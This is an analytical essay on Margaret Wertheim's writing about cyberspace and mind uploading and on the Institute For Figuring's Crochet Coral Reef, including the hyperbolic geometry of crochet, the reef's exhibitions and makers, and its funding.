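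Broderick adds that information is physical, since people can copy it and physical errors can turn it into nonsense. Similarly, no law of motion explains why a chess bishop may move only diagonally, but nobody concludes that chess takes place beyond physics. By the end of the chapter, Wertheim concedes much of this, saying that the self exists only because there is a body and that the "self-space" people share is not separate from physical space. She still claims that the language of physics cannot capture everything about human experience. Physics World's reviewer, who is comfortable with reductionism, expects that to stay true of vast areas of life.

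### The digital soul

Some enthusiasts wanted more from cyberspace than a place to play. William Gibson had popularised the word with his novel *Neuromancer* (1984), whose hero connects his nervous system to a computer network and experiences the return to his body as a fall into "meat". Another character survives death as a personality inside the network. Edwards (2000) notes in *The pearly gates of cyberspace* that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky and the robotics expert Hans Moravec seriously suggested that a human identity could persist in a computer simulation, an idea now usually called mind uploading. They assumed that a person is essentially a pattern of information, which a machine could copy from the brain and run on better hardware. Moravec's essay *Pigs in Cyberspace* predicts that thought would be faster in cyberspace, so more subjective time would pass. Others imagined using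 computers to reconstruct people who were already dead.

Some of the language was openly religious. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine said in 1995 that he had experienced "soul-data through silicon", a remark that Slashdot's *Review:The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace* repeats with approval. Mark Pesce, an expert in virtual reality software, wrote about the Holy Grail. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier recognised the source of the sense of transcendence and called it "a Christian idea".

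Wertheim agrees with Lanier. She describes cyberspace as an attempt to build "a technological substitute for the Christian space of Heaven". Early Christians, living in a disintegrating Roman Empire, looked forward to the New Jerusalem, the radiant city of the Book of Revelation, where there would be no death or injustice. She thinks Americans in the 1990s also felt that their society was past its peak, and computer enthusiasts offered them a realm with the same attractions. She calls the immortal self that would live there the "cyber-soul". She traces this idea of a self that consists of code and can leave the brain to Pythagoras, who believed that the soul was mathematical and returned after death to the realm of the number-gods.

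Tofts finds Wertheim's explanation of the timing the least convincing part of the book, because she offers no research connecting a worldwide rise in religious feeling with the appeal of the internet. Wertheim also reports that people used the internet mainly to socialise. The hope of a digital heaven may therefore have belonged to a few very quotable writers and engineers. Broderick points out that she names the wrong founder of the Extropians, a movement that hoped to defeat death through technology. The founder was the philosopher Max More.

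### Duties and bodies

Wertheim's main complaint is that the digital heaven has no ethics. Believers get "the immortality payoff of religion, but without any of the obligations", she writes in a passage quoted in the blog post *Cyber Soul-Space* (2010). The cyber-soul lacks the moral context that the soul had in Christianity and the original Pythagoreanism, and anyone with the right machine could be saved. She also fears for ordinary communities, arguing that someone who thinks of bodily life as an evil to escape has little reason to help a sick friend.

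This is a good reason not to treat uploading as a religion, but it is hardly an objection to it as a technology. Antibiotics also prolong life whether or not the patient deserves it. The sick friend is a poor example too, since anyone hoping to upload a friend's mind would want to keep the friend alive until the machine was ready. Wertheim also doubts that eternity in a computer would be bearable, because one can read Dante, Shakespeare and Einstein only so many times. Metanexus questions how she can know that eternal bliss in the presence of God would be less boring.

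Her argument about the body is stronger. Orthodox Christians taught that God made human beings in body as well as soul, and that people had a duty to live well in both. A heaven for pure minds is closer to Gnosticism, the ancient belief that the material world is a prison, and Edwards credits Wertheim with drawing that parallel. Wertheim also points out that the enthusiasts are inconsistent, because most of them want to keep the body's pleasures and give up only its weaknesses.

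Her fullest defence of the body is an argument with Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT who had studied MUD players. Turkle compared their several identities to windows on a computer screen, and one player called real life "just one more window". Another asked why the self with a body should have superior status. Wertheim answers that only this self really dies. A player can replace a dead character, and a programmer can restart a whole MUD after a crash. The self with a body also falls ill, feels pain and depends on people it cannot shut out by logging off.

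Wertheim also draws on her sister Christine's point that playing a character does not change who one is, because upbringing, society and genes have shaped the self, and changing it takes long psychological work. If sane people really did consist of several selves, it would also be hard to know which one to try for a murder.

This is convincing about MUDs, but it does not rule out a person surviving as a computer program, because an uploaded person, unlike a MUD player, would have no body to return to.

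### Whether the likeness to religion matters

Mind uploading may resemble the Christian afterlife and still be possible, just as aeroplanes could fly even though people had long imagined angels with wings. The resemblance is a reason to be wary of forecasters, because someone who longs to escape death may accept weak evidence that a machine will soon let them do so.

Later scholars have developed the comparison. In the religion and science journal *Zygon*, Lorrimar puts uploading in the same apocalyptic category as older religious hopes but finds their content markedly different. Lorrimar also draws on embodied cognition, the view that human thought depends on having a body. This is a better objection to uploading than its likeness to Heaven, because it concerns how minds work. It may not rule out uploading, since a programmer could try to simulate a body as well.

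In *The Machine in the Ghost*, Burdett and Leung argue that supporters of uploading claim to reject the supernatural but treat information as a supernatural realm. That seems truer of Kelly than of Moravec, who discusses how much computation can fit in a given amount of physical space and time. The kind of mind Moravec imagines would need hardware and electricity, and could die if either failed.

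A person hoping to survive should worry more about whether the copy would be the same person. If the scan did not harm the original, both would exist, and the original would still die. Wertheim's reply to Turkle comes close to this problem, but she does not develop it.

### Networks of relationships

In her last chapter, Wertheim turns to people who hoped that the internet would improve life on earth. Howard Rheingold, an early writer on online communities, thought it might restore the sense of community that Americans lost "when the malt shop became the mall". *Moderating Our Informational Desires* (2010), a page from the same blog, summarises Wertheim's doubts. Women were not entirely welcome online. Coffee houses had also promised open discussion but soon developed hierarchies. The critic Ziauddin Sardar feared a new Western imperialism that would reduce other cultures to museum pieces.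 Metanexus rejects this worry as paranoid, since people outside the West were already using the internet every day to criticise the West.

Wertheim nevertheless welcomes some aspects of cyberspace, and she explains why most fully in the cyberspace chapter. If part of the self goes into a MUD, part of it also goes into every letter and telephone call. People are always "leaking" into one another's lives in this way, but in the modern West they tend to forget it. The internet makes these connections visible. In the last chapter she adds that a network, like a human community, depends on good links between its parts, and that the people who share a world are jointly responsible for it.

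Metanexus doubts that anyone needs the internet to learn this, and says that the internet's clearest lesson so far is how much scope it gives to bigots and hackers. Wertheim would accept the first point, since for her the internet is a metaphor for something that was already true. Her examples show better than the metaphor that the internet can help people. A student whom Turkle calls Robert, whose father was an alcoholic, at one stage spent more than 120 hours a week in MUDs. He then began running one, which gave him a feeling of control and a place to talk about his emotions, and he came to think of it as practice for closer relationships offline. Wertheim also acknowledges the risks, describing a friend who nearly lost a long-term partner through an obsession with another online world.

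Reviewers disagreed about whether Wertheim was for or against the technological heaven. Kirkus Reviews' *The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace* says she builds a strong case for the spirituality of cyberspace and quotes her as calling it "an essentially positive vision". The Physics World reviewer was stunned that she claimed to have found the true space for the human soul. But Wark (1999), in *From Plato to Porno*, calls her "rightly sceptical" of such claims, and Mitchell also thinks she doubts them.

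Wark and Mitchell are right. In her introduction, quoted in a 2010 blog post titled *The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace*, Wertheim calls the trend towards seeing the internet as a paradise for disembodied souls "inherently problematic". Her positive vision, as Kirkus itself explains, rests on the network of human relationships. She welcomes cyberspace as a place where minds can meet but rejects the idea that souls can live there without bodies. The confusion is partly her fault, because she writes of a "metaphysical gateway" and of being "teleported", and says only late in the chapter that the self needs a body.

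### Against "the metaverse"

In May 2023 Wertheim returned to digital technology in two pieces. One was a newsletter post on dreams and nightmares about AI, which the Institute For Figuring's *AI as Symptom and Dream* (2023) announced. The other was an essay in The Brooklyn Rail, which had asked ten writers to choose a word about art and technology that they wanted to see either more often or never again. Wertheim chose "the metaverse" as the term she never wanted to see again. Mark Zuckerberg had given that name in 2021 to the virtual world his company planned to build.

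The word "metaverse" comes from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*, where it is a perfectly smooth, featureless planet, 65,000 kilometres around, with a single street running along its circumference. One company owns all the land and sells it. Wertheim calls this "hyperspatial-capitalism", because the owners have manufactured space itself and there can be no wilderness or common land. She thinks that Stephenson may have been mocking the idea, but that Zuckerberg was serious.

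Wertheim most dislikes the word "the", which implies that everyone will live in one virtual world. She says that in the 1990s she preferred "cyberspace" because it does not take the definite article and so allows many worlds. She points out that Renaissance painters followed the same rules of perspective, but nobody supposes that their pictures all belong to one space.

The grammatical argument is weak, because "space" also takes no article, yet Newton's space was completely unified, while "the internet" takes one and has no single owner. Wertheim's 1999 chapter also refers to "the cyber-realm" and treats it as one collective arena. Her worry about ownership is more serious, and it follows from the book's closing argument. If people who share a world are responsible for it together, they need some say in how it works. Even the MUDs fell short of this, since players could build their own rooms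 but the programmers, known as wizards or gods, designed the world.

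## The Institute For Figuring and the Crochet Coral Reef

By 2003 Wertheim had been writing about science for twenty years, and her figures on who reads science magazines had convinced her that most people needed another way to approach the subject. She also wanted more room for beauty, a word that scientific journals rarely use. Curwen (2015), in *Chat & Selfie*, gives this wish for beauty as her reason for starting the Institute For Figuring (IFF), which she and her twin sister Christine direct. Wertheim told On Being that she liked the word "figuring" because figures are numbers and diagrams, artists draw figures, and people figure things out. The initials are also the logician's abbreviation for "if and only if".

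Margaret learned physics and mathematics from equations and textbooks, while Christine learned by making things at art school. Christine was a painter before she turned to experimental writing, and she taught at the California Institute of the Arts (CalArts) until she retired. Artdaily's *The Crochet Coral Reef keeps spawning hyperbolically*, a reprint of a January 2024 New York Times article, describes Christine as the main artistic force behind the reef, while Margaret handles the science, mathematics and management. Margaret told Guernica that they use techniques from both science and art to make objects that have mathematical content and are also "aesthetically wondrous". They do not choose a scientific subject and then recruit artists to illustrate it.

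### Kindergarten for grown-ups

In *The beautiful math of coral*, a TED talk, Wertheim (2009) called the IFF's method "kindergarten for grown-ups". Friedrich Froebel, who founded the kindergarten in the nineteenth century, had worked on crystals, and he taught small children abstract ideas by giving them objects to play with. Wertheim wants adults to play in the same way with ideas that she met only as symbols at university. In *Figuring Forms* (2017), her examples include weaving the Platonic solids from bamboo sticks, cross-stitching a tessellation, and knitting the projective plane, a one-sided surface with no edge.

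The method suits Wertheim's view that people are bodies first, but does not require it. A Platonist could use the same bamboo solids and call them imperfect copies of ideal forms.

In 2012 Wertheim organised the building of a giant fractal from 48,912 business cards at the University of Southern California. A fractal is a shape whose parts repeat the pattern of the whole at smaller and smaller scales. Jeannine Mosely, an engineer and origami artist, had discovered this one. It is made by dividing a cube into 27 smaller cubes, removing the eight at the corners and the one in the middle, and repeating this with each of the 18 that remain. Three rounds leave 18³, or 5,832, small cubes. Each cube is made from six folded cards, and one more card covers each exposed face.

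More than 300 people built the model between January and August, according to the Institute For Figuring's *Mosely Snowflake Sponge* (2013). Boing Boing (2012) explains that Mosely first modelled it in software and divided the work into modules that beginners could fold. The difficult mathematics was therefore done before the volunteers started, but they could still see how fast the work grew, since a fourth round would have needed 18 times as many cubes.

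### How a surface frills

The mathematics of the Crochet Coral Reef starts with circles. On a flat plane, a circle twice as far from its centre is twice as long. On a sphere, circles round the north pole grow more slowly than that, and beyond the equator they shrink. On a hyperbolic surface they grow faster and faster. If r is the distance from the centre, measured along the surface, the circumference is 2πr on a plane, 2πR sin(r/R) on a sphere of radius R, and 2πR sinh(r/R) on a hyperbolic surface. In the last case R measures how gently the surface curves, and sinh is a function that soon grows exponentially. With R equal to 1, the circumferences are:

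| Distance from centre | Sphere | Plane | Hyperbolic surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 12.6 | 22.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 18.8 | 62.9 |

An edge 62.9 units long cannot lie flat where there is room for only 18.8, so it buckles into frills like the edge of a lettuce leaf.

Mathematicians had made hyperbolic surfaces from paper. Eugenio Beltrami taped together long thin triangles in 1868, and William Thurston later used thin circular strips. In 1997 Daina Taimina, a Latvian mathematician at Cornell University, saw a crumbling copy of Thurston's model at a workshop given by the geometer David Henderson. She wanted something sturdier for a course she was about to teach. She tried knitting, but the needles soon held too many stitches, so she turned to crochet.

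Taimina's rule is to crochet n stitches, add one, and repeat. Every n stitches in one row become n + 1 in the next, so each row is longer than the last by the same ratio. Starting from a row of 20 stitches, ten more rows lead to a row of 20 × (4/3)¹⁰, or about 355 stitches, with n = 3, and 20 × (6/5)¹⁰, or about 124, with n = 5. Another ten rows at n = 3 would lead to a row of about 6,300 stitches, which is why Wertheim found that the first rows took no time and the later ones took hours. In some patterns, the maker instead crochets n stitches and then works two into the next one, which reduces the ten-row figures to about 186 and 93.

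A larger n gives a gentler curve, and R is roughly (n + ½) times the height of a row. Taimina recalls in *Hyperbolic Crochet* that her first model, made with n = 2, came out small and very ruffled. She recommends n = 12 for the classroom.

As long as n stays the same, the curvature is the same everywhere. Margaret followed the rule exactly, but after a while the models all looked alike. Christine began to vary n, for example by adding a stitch after every third for a few rows, then after every fifth, then after every second. The results no longer had constant curvature and immediately looked like corals, because living things are irregular too. Corals and sea slugs are hyperbolic only in a loose sense, since their surfaces curve negatively but unevenly. Frills fit a large area into a small space, which helps an animal that filters its food from the water. The applied mathematician Shankar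 Venkataramani told The New York Times that frills also make an organism neither too stiff nor too floppy, so it can change shape with little energy.

### The parallel postulate

Euclid based his geometry on five postulates, which he assumed without proof. The fifth, in its usual modern form, says that through a point not on a straight line one can draw exactly one line that never meets the first. It looked so much like a theorem that mathematicians tried for two thousand years to derive it from the other four. In the 1820s and 1830s, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky explored what would follow if it were false and arrived at hyperbolic geometry, in which infinitely many lines pass through the point without meeting the first.

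Wertheim shows this on a crocheted model by stitching a line and several others through one point. The lines look curved, but the model folds along each of them, so they count as straight on a curved surface. At TED she called the model "the proof that the most famous postulate in mathematics is wrong". The Marginalian's *Truth, Beauty, Math and Crocheting* (2009) repeated the claim.

The claim is mistaken. Euclid's fifth postulate is true of a flat plane and false of a hyperbolic one. His other axioms hold on both, so the fifth does not follow from them. Taimina had explained this to Wertheim in an interview, *Crocheting the Hyperbolic Plane* (Wertheim, Henderson and Taimina, 2004). Mathematicians had settled the matter in the nineteenth century. A piece of crochet could not have settled it, because lines that stay apart on the wool might meet beyond its edge.

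Wertheim also told the TED audience that crochet is the only way mathematicians know to model these surfaces, and that computers can hardly do it. Beltrami and Thurston made paper models, though, and she herself led a workshop on paper models in 2025. The advantage of crochet over paper is that people can fold a model and pass it around a class without tearing it. Students can also stitch triangles on it and see that the angles add up to less than 180 degrees, with a smaller sum for larger triangles.

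More recently Wertheim has argued that Taimina was not the first to crochet hyperbolic surfaces. In an essay excerpted in the Institute For Figuring's *Catalog essay about Crochet Reef and the power of “vernacular mathematics”*, she points out that women had been making hyperbolic frills on doilies for at least a hundred years. Pattern books from the 1940s gave steps for making them, much like those of a computer program. She calls this "vernacular mathematics". The pattern writers knew how to control a frill, but that is different from knowing what it implies about parallel lines. The Institute For Figuring goes further and suggests that in some sense even a sea slug knows hyperbolic geometry. This is a very weak sense of "know", since the slug has the shape but can't do anything else with the knowledge.

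### The reef from 2005 to 2026

In December 2005 Christine said the models scattered over the sisters' coffee table looked like a coral reef. The sisters had grown up in Queensland, near the Great Barrier Reef, and scientists were beginning to report how warming seas were affecting corals. Christine and Margaret joked that if the real reef died, theirs would be something to remember it by. They posted an invitation on the IFF's website, expecting perhaps a dozen people to join in.

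The Andy Warhol Museum in Pittsburgh was one of the first to call, and it showed a small reef in 2007. The Chicago Humanities Festival then offered a 3,000-square-foot gallery. Margaret accepted without knowing what filling it would involve, and Christine, who did know, thought she was mad. They filled it in eight months. The organisers also asked local people to make their own reef. The IFF calls a reef made by a community a satellite reef, and people in New York and London soon made others.

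Some of the sisters' works deal directly with damage to the sea. The *Bleached Reef* is about corals left white and starving when heat drives out the algae that feed them. The *Toxic Reef* is about plastic, and at the Hayward Gallery in London in 2008 it included anemones made from newspaper delivery bags. For *The Midden* the sisters kept all the plastic that came into their home over two years. This is somewhat ironic, because makers also use synthetic yarn, which is plastic.

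Ralph Rugoff, who had worked with Wertheim on the Hayward's exhibition about outsiders, included the reef in the 2019 Venice Biennale. For the 2021 Helsinki Biennial, nearly 3,000 Finns made a satellite reef. The sisters and local curators also installed four sculptures in an old Russian ammunition bunker, made with recycled plastic, including more than 200 kilograms of offcuts from toilet-paper packaging. In Baden-Baden in 2022, about 4,000 people made the largest satellite reef so far, with about 40,000 pieces.

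The MIT Museum in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is showing the reef from 14 August 2026 to 14 February 2027. The exhibition includes *Five Fathoms Deep*, a wall of corals from Baden-Baden ten feet high and eighteen feet wide, and paper sculptures by the MIT computer scientist Erik Demaine and his father Martin. Wertheim and Erik Demaine are planning a work together. According to MIT, people at the university will make corals in workshops by combining hyperbolic crochet with curved origami, and the corals will form a wall mural in early 2027. The two crafts produce similar shapes, but a folder has to bend paper along curved creases because it cannot stretch, whereas a crocheter adds more surface.

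Wertheim also sees the reef as a metaphor for action on climate change. A single coral polyp is almost powerless, but billions of them built the Great Barrier Reef, and she hopes people can achieve as much by working together. The metaphor leaves out the hardest part of the problem. People readily volunteer to crochet because they enjoy it, but cutting emissions costs money, and everyone is tempted to leave it to somebody else.

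### Who makes a reef

Estimates of the number of makers have risen quickly. Guernica gave about 8,000 active participants in 2015, and the IFF's book of that year names more than 7,000. The IFF gave more than 20,000 in 2023, and The New York Times gave nearly 25,000 in January 2024. The Institute For Figuring's *Satellite Reef* puts the count at more than 30,000 by early 2025, and Artdaily's *MIT Museum to open 'Crochet Coral Reef' exhibition* (2026) repeats that number. The later figures seem rough, because the IFF added about 5,000 people between 2024 and 2025 while the number of satellite reefs stayed at 52. Wertheim reports that about 99 per cent of the makers are women.

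The Wertheims take care to credit the reef's makers. The museum in Linz, Austria, projected the names of its 2,000 makers on the gallery walls, and the MIT Museum is displaying the names of all 4,000 makers from Baden-Baden. The sisters compare the reef to scientific papers with thousands of authors.

The Wertheim sisters keep control of the reef project. The Institute For Figuring says that anyone may use hyperbolic crochet freely but that the project is "protected". It makes satellite reefs only with institutions, which must first sign an agreement. The sisters guide the local curators who arrange the pieces, and the 2022 catalogue's title begins with their names. The makers are therefore more like a film crew, all credited but working under two directors, than like a paper's co-authors. This seems a reasonable way to organise thousands of strangers, but it is less collective than the coral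 metaphor suggests.

Critics have mostly been friendly. In X-TRA's *Hyperbolic Crochet Coral Reefs*, Leslie Dick argues that the project refutes the idea that craft is empty of thought. She values the hours of repetitive stitching because they allow a reverie in which unexpected thoughts can surface. Dick taught at CalArts, as Christine did, and later wrote an essay for the IFF's book. The theorist Donna Haraway praises the reef as "playful, serious, mathematical" in the 2022 catalogue. Neither writer is fully independent of the project, though their arguments may still be right.

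### Science funders

Wertheim expected scientists to love the reef and the art world to ignore it, but she says the opposite happened. In 2015 she told Guernica that every science foundation she had approached had told her not to bother applying. One senior programme officer, she said, doubted that he could persuade his board that there was "any real science in a bunch of women knitting". In *Making Math* (2024), Wertheim writes that the officer himself doubted there was real science in the project. She also writes that National Science Foundation staff told her she would have a better chance if she wrote a computer program to simulate the shapes.

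In 2015 Wertheim said it was her "supposition" that gender had a lot to do with the refusals. The remark about knitting supports her in one case. In 2024 she offered another explanation, that science funders prefer academic institutions working in the usual ways. Both could be true, but Wertheim is the only source for this account. Some scientific institutions have supported the reef. The Smithsonian's natural history museum has exhibited it, and the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute sponsored a blackboard of its geometry in Venice.

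The money has come mainly from the art world and from charities such as the Annenberg and Andy Warhol foundations. By 2016 the reef had no core funding, according to the Institute For Figuring's *Inquiries*. The IFF still operates, but on a small budget. Cause IQ's *The Institute for Figuring*, which summarises its tax filings, lists 2023 revenue of $106,275, none of it from grants or donations, and expenses of $154,381.

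Wertheim has defended the reef's lack of technology by comparing it with mathematics. In 2015 she told Guernica that mathematicians value proofs done by hand above all others and that some would not accept a computer's. That comparison has dated, because mathematicians now accept computer-checked proofs. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain proof-checking software, certified Levent Alpöge's proof of the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The better defence of crochet is that people learn from it.

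### What the makers learn

No published study seems to have measured what people learn by making the reef. Wertheim says that hyperbolic geometry baffled her at university, where she took it largely on faith, and that crocheting it taught her "in a very deep way" what it was. But she had already studied mathematics at degree level. Taimina found that the crocheted models helped her students understand quickly, but most of the students only handled models she had made, and they were taking a geometry course at the time.

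There is also some reason to doubt that crocheting teaches people geometry. A person can follow the rule perfectly without thinking about geometry, as doily-makers did for a century, and the reverie that Dick admires seems poorly suited to learning about parallel lines. At the Carnegie Museum of Art in Pittsburgh, 281 people made a satellite reef. While they worked, the curator Alyssa Velazquez heard them talk about local rivers, recycling, and the chance to crochet something other than baby bootees.

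Makers who experiment may learn more. Wertheim describes boxes of astonishing forms from Helen Bernasconi, who lives on a sheep farm in Australia and found them by varying the rule. Someone who does that must notice how adding stitches more or less often changes the shape, which is geometry even if she never hears the word "curvature". A researcher could find out how common this learning is by asking people, before and after a workshop, what happens to a frill if they add stitches more often and what the angles of a triangle on a crocheted surface add up to.
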